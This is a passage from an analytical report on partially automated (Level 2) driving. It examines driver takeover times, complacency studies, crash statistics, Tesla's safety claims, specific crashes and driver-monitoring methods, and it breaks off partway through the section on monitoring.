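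The distance at which a driver can recognise a stopped car as a danger depends on light, weather, the bend of the road and whether the car has its hazard lights on. A driver who recognises the danger at 150 metres, for example, has 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, before they must be braking hard. A driver who needs five seconds hits the stopped car before touching the brake. At 250 metres, the driver has 5.8 seconds, which is enough for most people but not for someone who needs ten. Steering round the car may take less room than stopping, but the next lane must be clear.

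Traffic can reduce the margin much further. If the Level 2 car is travelling at 70 miles an hour, two seconds behind a van, and the van swerves at the last moment, the stopped car appears 63 metres away. No driver can stop in that distance, with or without automation.

### Measured takeover times

Experimenters usually measure takeover time, the interval between a takeover request or critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, all using automation at Level 2 or above with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Mean takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures describe group averages,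 so they don't show how long the slowest drivers in each group took.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
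| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, against none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against first | −1.00 s |

The figure for closed eyes comes from five studies at most. Holding a device has a large effect because the driver has to put it down. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms from another task back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the signal to take over. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

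The first row of the table makes all the others harder to interpret. The time budget is the time between the signal and the collision or system limit, and drivers with a larger budget use more of it. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. A takeover time therefore reflects how rushed a driver feels as well as how fast they can act. A mean of 20 seconds in an experiment with a 60-second countdown does not show that anyone needed 20 seconds.

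The averages probably understate how long drivers would take on the road. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and practice alone shortened response times by about a second. Nearly all took place in simulators, which could bias the times in either direction. For example, people who feel no danger may feel no need to hurry. More importantly, the averages leave out participants who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

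Later analyses agree only in part. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, found that takeover times were 64.7 per cent shorter with a takeover request and 1.8 per cent longer for each extra second of time budget. Times were also 36.7 per cent longer when the request was urgent, whereas Zhang and colleagues found faster responses in urgent situations. The two analyses may be measuring different things, since an alarm can be urgent in tone when the situation is not. Traffic was associated with shorter times in the later analysis and longer times in the earlier one. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that most of the factors it examined had no significant effect. Because the findings differ so much, no single takeover time applies to drivers in general.

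### Norman's ten seconds

If Norman's "at least 10 seconds" refers to the time before a driver does anything, these experiments contradict it. The average driver acted in under three seconds, and in the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, people braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. Norman cites no particular study for his figure, which is closer to the time some reviewers recommend allowing. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews. According to one, less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is adequate.

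But Norman was writing about the time needed to notice and understand a problem, and takeover time does not measure understanding. In many experiments the clock stops when the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A startled driver can do either before knowing what is in the next lane. In some experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. According to Liang's *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), drivers given more time generally take over later and perform better.

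Drivers can therefore act in less than ten seconds, and it has not been shown that they need at least ten to understand the situation. The third premise does not depend on the ten-second figure, because in the motorway example with recognition at 150 metres, even the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is slightly longer than the 2.6 seconds available.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and waited

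Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that a driver can be looking at a hazard and still fail to act. They tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, in three experiments on a test track. Each participant sat in a Volvo that followed a lead car for half an hour, mostly at 70 kilometres an hour, steering and keeping its distance almost faultlessly. The Volvo then came to an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could see the obstacle across a bend 14 seconds before they would reach it, but then the lead car hid it again. About three seconds before the collision point, the lead car swerved round it.

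In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 participants that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. No system reminded them to watch the road. All of them looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away for more than eight. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The Volvo braked automatically this time. Only one participant steered before it braked, and five more steered afterwards. Two of these six were unaware that they had steered, which shows that a quick reaction may involve little understanding.

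For the second experiment, 16 participants read a two-page manual that stressed the limits of the system and the driver's responsibility. They also received warnings when they looked away for too long. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and six participants did not correct it. After 30 minutes it drove towards the rubbish bag without braking, and five hit it. All five had been looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the collision. The drift should have shown them that the car could fail, but either they did not apply the lesson to a different kind of failure or they had regained their trust in the 15 minutes since.

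The third experiment added classroom training for 60 new participants, including a video in which the system failed to detect an obstacle and the driver had to brake or steer. Of the 30 who were only reminded to watch the road, seven crashed, compared with nine of the 30 who also had to keep their hands on the wheel. That difference could be due to chance. Eight of the crashes were into the inflatable car and eight into the bag.

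In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.84 among those who avoided the obstacle. Most of the trained drivers who crashed realised too late that they had to act. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one explained. A driver in a manual car would have no reason to wait and see, so good automation had slowed the step where the driver works out what is wrong.

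In about 15 of the 21 crashes, the driver had kept looking ahead for the last five seconds, as the paper's subtitle, "eyes on threat", suggests. Looking away still mattered. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in those five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. Some of the drivers who kept looking ahead may have looked without noticing the obstacle, since several said they had not seen it until the lead car swerved. Victor and colleagues think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what the car would do.

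The crash rate can't be assumed to hold on real roads. The participants knew they were in an experiment, two test leaders rode with them, and some of those who crashed thought that hitting the target would probably not be dangerous. Nobody drove the route manually for comparison. It is more certain that detailed instruction, eyes on the road and hands on the wheel together did not ensure a response.

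This limits what any remedy based on gaze can do. The reminders worked as intended. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them looked ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for drivers who did not. The reminders may well have prevented crashes, although the experiments cannot show how many, because the car in the first one braked by itself. But an eye-tracking camera cannot detect what the driver expects the car to do. A system that treated gaze as proof of readiness would have classified most of the drivers who crashed as ready.

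### Silent failures and unprompted takeovers

More recent work includes some comparisons that the Volvo experiments lacked. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on displays that show drivers what the system has detected and where it plans to go, cites an experiment in which people braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than in manual driving. In another experiment, the car silently stopped keeping its lane, and drivers who were busy with something else reacted more slowly and strayed out of the lane more often.

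The kind of hazard also matters. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had each participant take over in a simulator for both a pedestrian and a crash ahead, with no other task, while holding a conversation and while doing a memory exercise. The hazard made more difference than the task, and manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant effect of purely mental or auditory tasks, but tasks that occupied the eyes or hands slowed people down, so these results do not show that phones are harmless.

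Even after a driver decides to act, the system can resist their steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In one mode, the driver and the system turned the wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In the other, the system gave way once the driver pushed hard enough. The more the two forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, and they complained when it resisted their steering. The drivers had been warned that the system might fail and that they would need to intervene, so they had less reason than Volvo's participants to wait for the car to act.

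Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads from 364 drivers. They reviewed the video and discarded takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at lights, which left 6,206. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged, usually by less than a tenth of a second. The faster their car was closing on the one ahead, compared with what a model of human braking predicted, the more likely drivers were to take over.

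In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The danger therefore often continues after the driver first presses the brake. Across the takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

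The 78.5 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the time to collision can go on falling at first even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres a second, that is 2.5 metres per second squared, but steady braking at just over half that rate would still prevent a collision. The situations that Wang and Zhou labelled rapid closing are more worrying. They made up 43 per cent of 749 safety-critical cases, and in 40 per cent of them the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30 per cent of the rapid-closing cases, the recorded signals omitted a vehicle visible in the video, registered it late or misrepresented it. The recordings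 don't show which component was at fault, but to the driver these would have looked like silent failures.

### The driver who is already watching

A defender of Level 2 can object that many of these experiments studied drivers who were not supervising the car. Someone who has been watching a film on a tablet must put it down and look back at the road, while a Level 2 driver who follows the rules is already watching the road. On this view, the third premise does not apply to drivers who supervise properly. The Volvo results partly support this objection, since 55 of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake for the obstacle avoided it.

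The statistical model in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much time a driver saves by watching the road. For an urgent Level 2 failure with no alarm and no other traffic to consider, it predicts a mean takeover time of about 1.8 seconds for a driver with no visual task and 2.5 seconds for one looking at a handheld device. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 22 metres in the extra 0.7 seconds, which could easily decide whether there is a crash. But the difference is smaller than one would expect from the objection. It also understates the benefit of watching, because the averages exclude people who never respond, and a driver looking at a phone is more likely to be one of them when no alarm sounds.

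So the objection is right that a watchful driver can often respond in time, but a carmaker cannot rely on this without showing that drivers do watch. The evidence on vigilance and complacency gives reason to doubt that they do. A watchful driver also has to expect to act, and the Volvo drivers stopped expecting to within half an hour in a car that drove well. The recordings of real takeovers cannot show how many other drivers make the same mistake, because a driver who waits for the car to brake does not take over.

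## Driver behaviour and crashes with Level 2 on real roads

Researchers study how people supervise Level 2 cars without staged failures by putting cameras in the cars and recording drivers on their usual trips. The recordings show how often drivers use a phone or eat, but they contain too few crashes to establish whether these distractions lead to injuries. Establishing that takes crash reports and insurance claims from many thousands of cars.

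### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, ran one such trial with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between November 2016 and May 2019, they lent two 2017 Volvo S90 saloons to commuters around Boston, who each had a car for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed for use with hands on the wheel. If a sensor in the wheel detected no steering force for too long, the car prompted the driver to steer.

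IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported the first results, from ten people in the Volvos and ten in a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but does not steer. The team later found mistakes in its coding of the Volvo video, recoded all of it and dropped the Range Rover from the analysis. In the corrected analysis, the Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

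Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, added 19 more drivers to the original ten. Volvo had updated the software twice during the trial, so they analysed three groups separately. Group A was the original ten. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the automated steering working in more places, such as curves and exits without lane lines. Group C drove after the second update, which made the warnings to steer escalate in colour and sound. Analysts coded the video for visual-manual activity, which includes holding a phone, using the car's screen, eating, grooming and reading. The table gives the percentage of time drivers spent on these activities while driving on motorways at more than 25 miles an hour.

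| Group | Drivers | Hours with Pilot Assist | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 10 | 3.0 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 9 | 25.9 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it for the first fortnight. In the second fortnight, the share of their Pilot Assist time spent on other activities more than tripled. Growing trust in the car is a better explanation than a vigilance decrement, which sets in within minutes and should disappear after a night's sleep. From the beginning, Group C's drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice the share when they drove without it.

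These percentages are based on little driving. The 29 drivers used Pilot Assist for about 31 hours in total, and Group C accounts for 26 of those hours. Group B's figure of 24.7 per cent represents about nine minutes out of roughly 36, and nearly all of those nine minutes were spent on things like eating and grooming. For Group A, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight could be due to chance.

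The hands-off result is weaker still. In the second fortnight, Group A's odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 88. These drivers had both hands off for 6.2 per cent of about an hour, or less than four minutes. Group B hardly ever let go of the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups in the study did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, this was true only of Group C. When each fortnight is weighted by its hours, Group A spent about 11 per cent of its Pilot Assist time on other activities and 14 per cent of its manual time, and Group B about 11 and 12 per cent. The evidence for those two groups is in how their behaviour changed during the month,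 which is short compared with how long people usually own a car.

It is not certain why Group C was so different. Its drivers had the updated software, but the researchers had also recruited them by how many motorway miles they drove, and had trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits than on its limits. Reagan and colleagues think the software changes probably influenced behaviour, but acknowledge that other differences, such as how much each group drove, may also have played a part. Escalating warnings did not stop these nine drivers from picking things up, but drivers without the warnings might have done so even more.

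The cars in the trial date from 2017. Newer cars steer better, which gives drivers more reason to trust them, and many now use a camera to check where the driver is looking. We can't tell from the trial which change matters more. Its measure is also an imperfect guide to attention, because a driver can eat an apple while watching the road or daydream with both hands on the wheel.

### Evidence that drivers keep watching

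Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019), also at MIT, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, that drivers used Autopilot a great deal and still kept what they called functional vigilance, an ability to step in when it mattered. They fitted cameras to 21 Teslas and recorded about 323,000 miles of ordinary driving, roughly a third of it with Autopilot on. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, picked out those where the car had been heading for trouble, and judged how the driver had dealt with it.

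Whether drivers catch failures is a better test of supervision than how often they eat or text, because catching failures is a Level 2 driver's job. A driver who glances at a text on an empty road and still catches every failure has done that job. The sample is also much larger than Volvo's in miles, though not in people.

Like Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers, the analysis starts from moments when the system disengaged, so it leaves out most of the failures that drivers missed. It would also leave out failures that endangered the car for a second and then resolved themselves, though these are evidence of inattention.

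The drivers were also unusually well placed to stay alert. They had chosen an early version of an expensive new technology and agreed to let researchers film them using it. By the study's figures, Autopilot disengaged at least once every six miles on average. People who must step in that often have a reason to watch and plenty of practice at it, so they should do fairly well if the argument's second premise, which concerns rare failures, is right. The study is good evidence that owners could supervise the Autopilot of that time, but weak evidence about a system that goes for months without needing help.

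### What the UK's review found

The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems, all with data from 2017 or later. Thirty used real cars, and most of the rest used simulators. Overall, drivers paid less attention, were less aware of their surroundings and monitored less well with a Level 2 system than when driving manually.

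The review covers several studies similar to the Volvo and MIT work. In one 20-month study, drivers used to Level 2 were nearly twice as likely to do something else with the system on as when they drove themselves, whereas newcomers tended to do other things less when it was on. In another, experienced Autopilot users shifted their gaze down and towards the centre of the dashboard as soon as they switched the system on. But Tesla owners in a US study kept their eyes on the road 89 per cent of the time with Autopilot engaged. The other 11 per cent is about 40 seconds in every six minutes, and it matters a good deal whether drivers look away in many short glances or a few long ones.

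Evidence was mixed on how engaged drivers feel and how hard they find the work. Four on-road studies found drivers as engaged when using the system as when driving without it, but all four used drivers new to the automation, and novelty may have kept them interested. Most studies of workload found little or no difference from manual driving, which suggests that supervising a car is neither effortless nor exhausting.

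These results conflict partly because drivers differed in their experience with the system. Drivers tend to behave well at first and relax as they come to trust the car, so a study of new users over one afternoon will usually have reassuring results. Many of the 59 studies were like this, with a single short drive, a small sample and a researcher in the car. Only five followed people's everyday driving over a long period, and only one of the 59 took place in the UK.

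The Department for Transport also warns policymakers against applying these findings too readily to newer systems that start manoeuvres themselves. It calls for comparisons of crashes and near misses between people who use driver assistance and people who don't, because almost everything it reviewed concerns behaviour rather than injury.

### Drivers asleep

Researchers in the field trials mostly looked for phone use and glances away from the road, but in 2026 reports accumulated of drivers who seemed to be asleep. NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people sleeping in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from that year. US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a September letter to the US transportation secretary, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He asked whether the regulator had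 tested how Tesla's safeguards respond when a driver wears sunglasses or blocks the camera inside the car.

The videos involve Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, and CNA notes that Tesla requires "fully attentive" drivers for both. Digital Trends (2026) describes a driver in large sunglasses who was filmed in July, apparently asleep, at about 100 kilometres an hour on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. By November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described dozens of dangerous instances in the United States and Canada.

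These videos show that a Level 2 car can keep driving while the person at the wheel seems to be unconscious, but not how often this happens. Someone nearby has to notice, film the driver and post the video, and a sleeping driver in a Tesla is more likely to attract attention than one in an old saloon, which will leave the road within seconds. A passer-by can't tell which system is on or be certain that the driver isn't pretending. If 2026 produced more videos than earlier years, the cause could be more sleeping, more cars with the system, or more people looking out for sleeping drivers.

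The Department for Transport cites a survey of 1,137 Level 2 users in the Netherlands in which 1 per cent, or about 11 people, admitted to sleeping at least occasionally while the system was on. This gives only a rough idea of how common sleeping might be, since some who had done it will not have admitted it. The survey also has no figure for how many of the same people nod off when they drive themselves.

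Some evidence suggests that Level 2 automation makes tired drivers sleepier. In a Swedish motorway experiment described in the same review, drivers became sleepier at night with a Level 2 system than without it, but the system made little or no difference by day. A Dutch study found no effect, but it had only 16 participants and each drive lasted ten minutes. The risk therefore seems to fall on drivers who are already tired, who are also the most tempted to rely on the system.

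### How many failures a driver can afford to miss

If drivers watch less carefully with Level 2, whether more people get hurt depends on how often the system needs them to intervene. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

An unaided driver crashes once every 500,000 miles. A Level 2 system makes an error that its driver must correct once every *D* miles, and the driver misses a share *m* of these errors. If we assume for simplicity that every missed error causes a crash and that nothing else does, the supervised car crashes once every *D*/*m* miles. It does at least as well as the unaided driver only if *D*/*m* is at least 500,000, so *m* can be no higher than *D*/500,000.

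If the system makes an error every 1,000 miles, the driver can miss at most 0.2 per cent of them without crashing more often than a person driving alone. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the limit rises to 2 per cent. But suppose the driver missed 0.1 per cent of the original system's errors, crashing once every 1,000,000 miles, then grows complacent with the improved system and misses 3 per cent. The car now crashes about once every 333,000 miles. That is three times as often as before, although the system makes a tenth as many errors, and more often than a person driving alone.

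The table continues the example on the pessimistic assumption that each tenfold improvement makes the driver thirty times as likely to miss an error, until the driver misses every error.

| Miles between errors | Highest miss rate that matches unaided driving | Assumed miss rate | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 3% | 333,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 90% | 111,000 |
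| 500,000 | 100% | 100% | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | No limit | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Once the system can go 500,000 miles between errors, the car crashes no more often than an unaided driver would, even if the person supervising it misses every error. Supervision could still help, since a driver who caught half the remaining errors would halve the crashes. The danger lies at intermediate levels of reliability, where the system works well enough that the driver stops paying attention but still makes too many errors to go unsupervised. In this example, a system a hundred times as reliable as the original is involved in nine times as many crashes.

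The thirtyfold rise is an illustration of what could go wrong, and laboratory evidence suggests a much smaller rise. When targets became fifty times rarer, luggage screeners missed four times as large a share of them. A Level 2 driver who followed that pattern would crash less often with each improvement in the automation. But the screeners had to keep looking at each image, whereas a driver may pick up a phone or fall asleep, and nobody has measured how much that adds to the risk.

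The early rows allow a driver to miss very few errors, and a sleeping driver misses all of them. If the system errs every 1,000 miles, a driver who slept through just 0.2 per cent of the distance, or 2 miles in every 1,000, would use up the whole allowance even if they caught every error while awake.

The calculation treats every missed error as a crash, but on real roads many missed errors end harmlessly. If only one in ten led to a crash, all the permitted miss rates would be ten times as high, and a car could match the unaided driver without supervision at 50,000 miles between errors. The calculation also shows why test-track results should not be used as road estimates. In Volvo's experiments, 28 per cent of drivers failed to avoid an obstacle that their car did not respond to. If drivers missed that share of errors on the road, and an error came every 1,000 miles, Level 2 cars would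 crash about every 3,600 miles, which they plainly do not. Errors that sudden must be much rarer on the road, or most errors must be much easier to catch.

Neither *D* nor *m* is public for any car on sale. Regulators mostly learn of errors through complaints and crash reports. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. It had more than 50 reports of violations and a series of crashes, and according to CNA it concluded that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". That is about one report for every 58,000 vehicles. The true number of errors must be far higher, since a driver who brakes in time has little reason to report the error.

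### Crash reports and insurance claims

Crash and insurance records measure the outcome directly, so neither number is needed to interpret them. They consistently show no clear effect of partial automation on crashes in either direction.

Researchers have much better evidence for the safety features that usually come with Level 2 than for Level 2 itself. Automatic emergency braking, for example, works whether or not a Level 2 system is on, and Reagan and colleagues cite several studies in which cars with such features had significantly fewer crashes. Field tests also suggested some benefit from adaptive cruise control, probably because it keeps a longer gap to the car ahead. But in 2020 IIHS found no evidence, in field tests or insurance claims, of a further benefit from adding automatic lane centring, which turns adaptive cruise control into Level 2.

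In 2024 analyses of Nissan and BMW models, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), again found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with the system crashed less than those without it, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have used the system. Something else about the cars or their owners therefore probably explains at least part of the difference. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience and not a safety feature. In April 2026, Claims Journal reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, had reached a similar view of hands-free systems.

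These findings count equally against makers' claims that Level 2 is a safety feature and the belief that it must be causing a wave of crashes. Drivers may be taking more risks while the system prevents some crashes, so that the two effects roughly cancel, or both effects may be small.

The records may also be too coarse to detect a real change, because an insurer knows that a car has the system but not whether it was on. Volvo's volunteers used Pilot Assist for about 23 per cent of their motorway time, and Reagan and colleagues put motorways and similar roads at about a third of the miles that Americans drive. If other owners behave the same way, the system is on for around 8 per cent of all miles. Because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, doubling the crash risk on those miles would raise an owner's total crashes by less than 8 per cent, and halving it would reduce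 them by less than 4 per cent. Differences between the people who buy the option and those who don't could easily hide an effect of that size.

### Tesla's own figures

Tesla does know when its systems are on, and its statistics look far better. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the average for all US vehicles at one every 702,000 miles or so. Taken at face value, these figures make Autopilot more than six times as safe as driving a Tesla by hand and nine times as safe as driving an average car.

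The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile with or without Autopilot. Suppose, as another illustration, that drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles and a third of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot would average one crash every 1.54 million miles and manual driving one every 667,000, making Autopilot appear 2.3 times as safe.

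Road type alone would not produce a sixfold gap in that example, so other differences would have to contribute if the system had no effect. Drivers may switch Autopilot off in rain, roadworks and other conditions where crashes are more likely. In the comparison with all US vehicles, Teslas are newer than average and have automatic braking that many older cars lack, and their owners tend to be older and richer than the average driver. The crash counts in that comparison also differ, since Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, while the national figure relies on police reports.

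In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, Noah Goodall (2023) tried to correct earlier Tesla crash figures. Most of Autopilot's advantage over Teslas using only active safety features disappeared when he adjusted for road type, and the rest when he also adjusted for driver age. He had to base these adjustments on other data because Tesla had not published enough detail. His result shows that the raw figures can't support Tesla's claim, but it doesn't show that Autopilot is useless or dangerous. Tesla could largely settle the matter by releasing crash and mileage data for its cars with the system on and off, broken down by road type, weather and driver age.

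### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had closed four lanes after a fatal crash about an hour earlier. Police video shows the Tesla arriving at speed. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reported that both officers were seriously injured and the Tesla's driver had minor injuries. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026), citing the CHP's statement, reported that flares and cones marked the closure and several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing.

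The rest comes from the driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, who told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving (FSD) mode. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact. The CHP had not released the car's model or software version. A week after the crash, Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) added that police had not said whether the car gave any warnings, whether the driver responded to them, or whether he faced charges.

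If his account is right, the software drove into a closure that almost any driver who was awake would have noticed, and the driver monitoring did not wake him in time. But a man who was asleep is a poor witness to what his car was doing, and after injuring two police officers he may prefer to at least partly blame the software. The car's data logs could show whether his account is right.

The crash may be part of a pattern. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas on Autopilot that had hit stopped emergency vehicles, starting from 11 crashes. In June 2024, a Tesla in Fullerton, California, hit a police car parked at the scene of an earlier fatal crash, and the officer jumped clear. The driver admitted using self-driving mode while on his phone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). In this case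 too, the public evidence that the system was on came from the driver.

People also hit parked police cars when driving without assistance software. KTVU's *Oakland police officer arrested on DUI after allegedly crashing Tesla* describes another collision, at about 3 a.m. on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, between a Tesla and a CHP cruiser that was blocking a lane after a wreck. Police arrested the driver, an off-duty officer, on suspicion of drunk driving, and the report mentions no driver assistance. A list of Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles could include both crashes, though alcohol may explain this one and a sleeping supervisor the other.

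### From single crashes to rates

Vehicle data can confirm that a system was on, which a driver's account cannot, but it may not show what caused a crash. On 30 September 2026 a Tesla left the road in Naples, Florida, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. Tesla told NHTSA that either Autopilot or FSD was "Verified Engaged", meaning that the company had checked its own data. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that Tesla withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was designed for that road. Florida's highway patrol had not determined the cause.

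In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) describes similar redactions after a Tesla crossed the central reservation of Route 55 and killed a man. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found in November that other federal records had the same problem. Without the redacted details, an outsider can't tell whether the system made an error that the driver missed, or the driver caused the crash while the system was nominally on.

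In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in another fatal Tesla crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Such a crash is not evidence that the driver failed to supervise the automation, though it can look much the same in a headline.

Even a complete and accurate list of crashes would not give a crash rate, which also depends on the number of miles driven. At the 2014 US rate of about one death per 100 million miles, about 30 people would die over 3 billion miles driven with a Level 2 system that had no effect on safety, and each death could lead to an investigation and a video. Thirty deaths would be a better record than average over 10 billion miles, but a much worse one over 1 billion. Motorways have a lower death rate than other roads, so a system used there would have to beat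 a lower figure to count as an improvement.

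## Whether monitoring and interface design can hold attention

Many Level 2 cars now have a camera pointed at the driver's face and software that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away for too long. If this works, people's weakness as supervisors matters much less, because the car can correct a lapse in attention before the automation fails. The argument's fourth premise is that no practical design restores enough attention.

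There is a good case that monitoring can hold drivers' attention. A camera can watch a driver continuously and detect a glance at a phone within seconds. Laboratory work gives some reason to expect reminders to help, since regular feedback slows the vigilance decrement, and Volvo's test-track drivers looked ahead more when the car reminded them to. A car can also shut off the system for drivers who keep ignoring its reminders, which gives them a reason to watch the road even on days when nothing goes wrong. Owners seem willing to accept these measures. Fleet Management Weekly's *IIHS many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* reports that the vast majority of surveyed drivers who had received attention reminders found them helpful. Most respondents also agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer, after learning what lockouts were for.

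Nor does monitoring have to make anyone a perfect supervisor. A device that halved the miss rate would halve the number of uncaught failures.

### How a car checks on its driver

The older monitoring method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel usually pushes it slightly, and a sensor detects the push. If the sensor detects nothing for a set time, the car warns the driver to hold the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise gives its first warning after 15 seconds in its hands-required mode, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

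Torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or hang a weight on it and let go. Drivers can also ignore the requirement to keep their hands on the wheel for most of a trip. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

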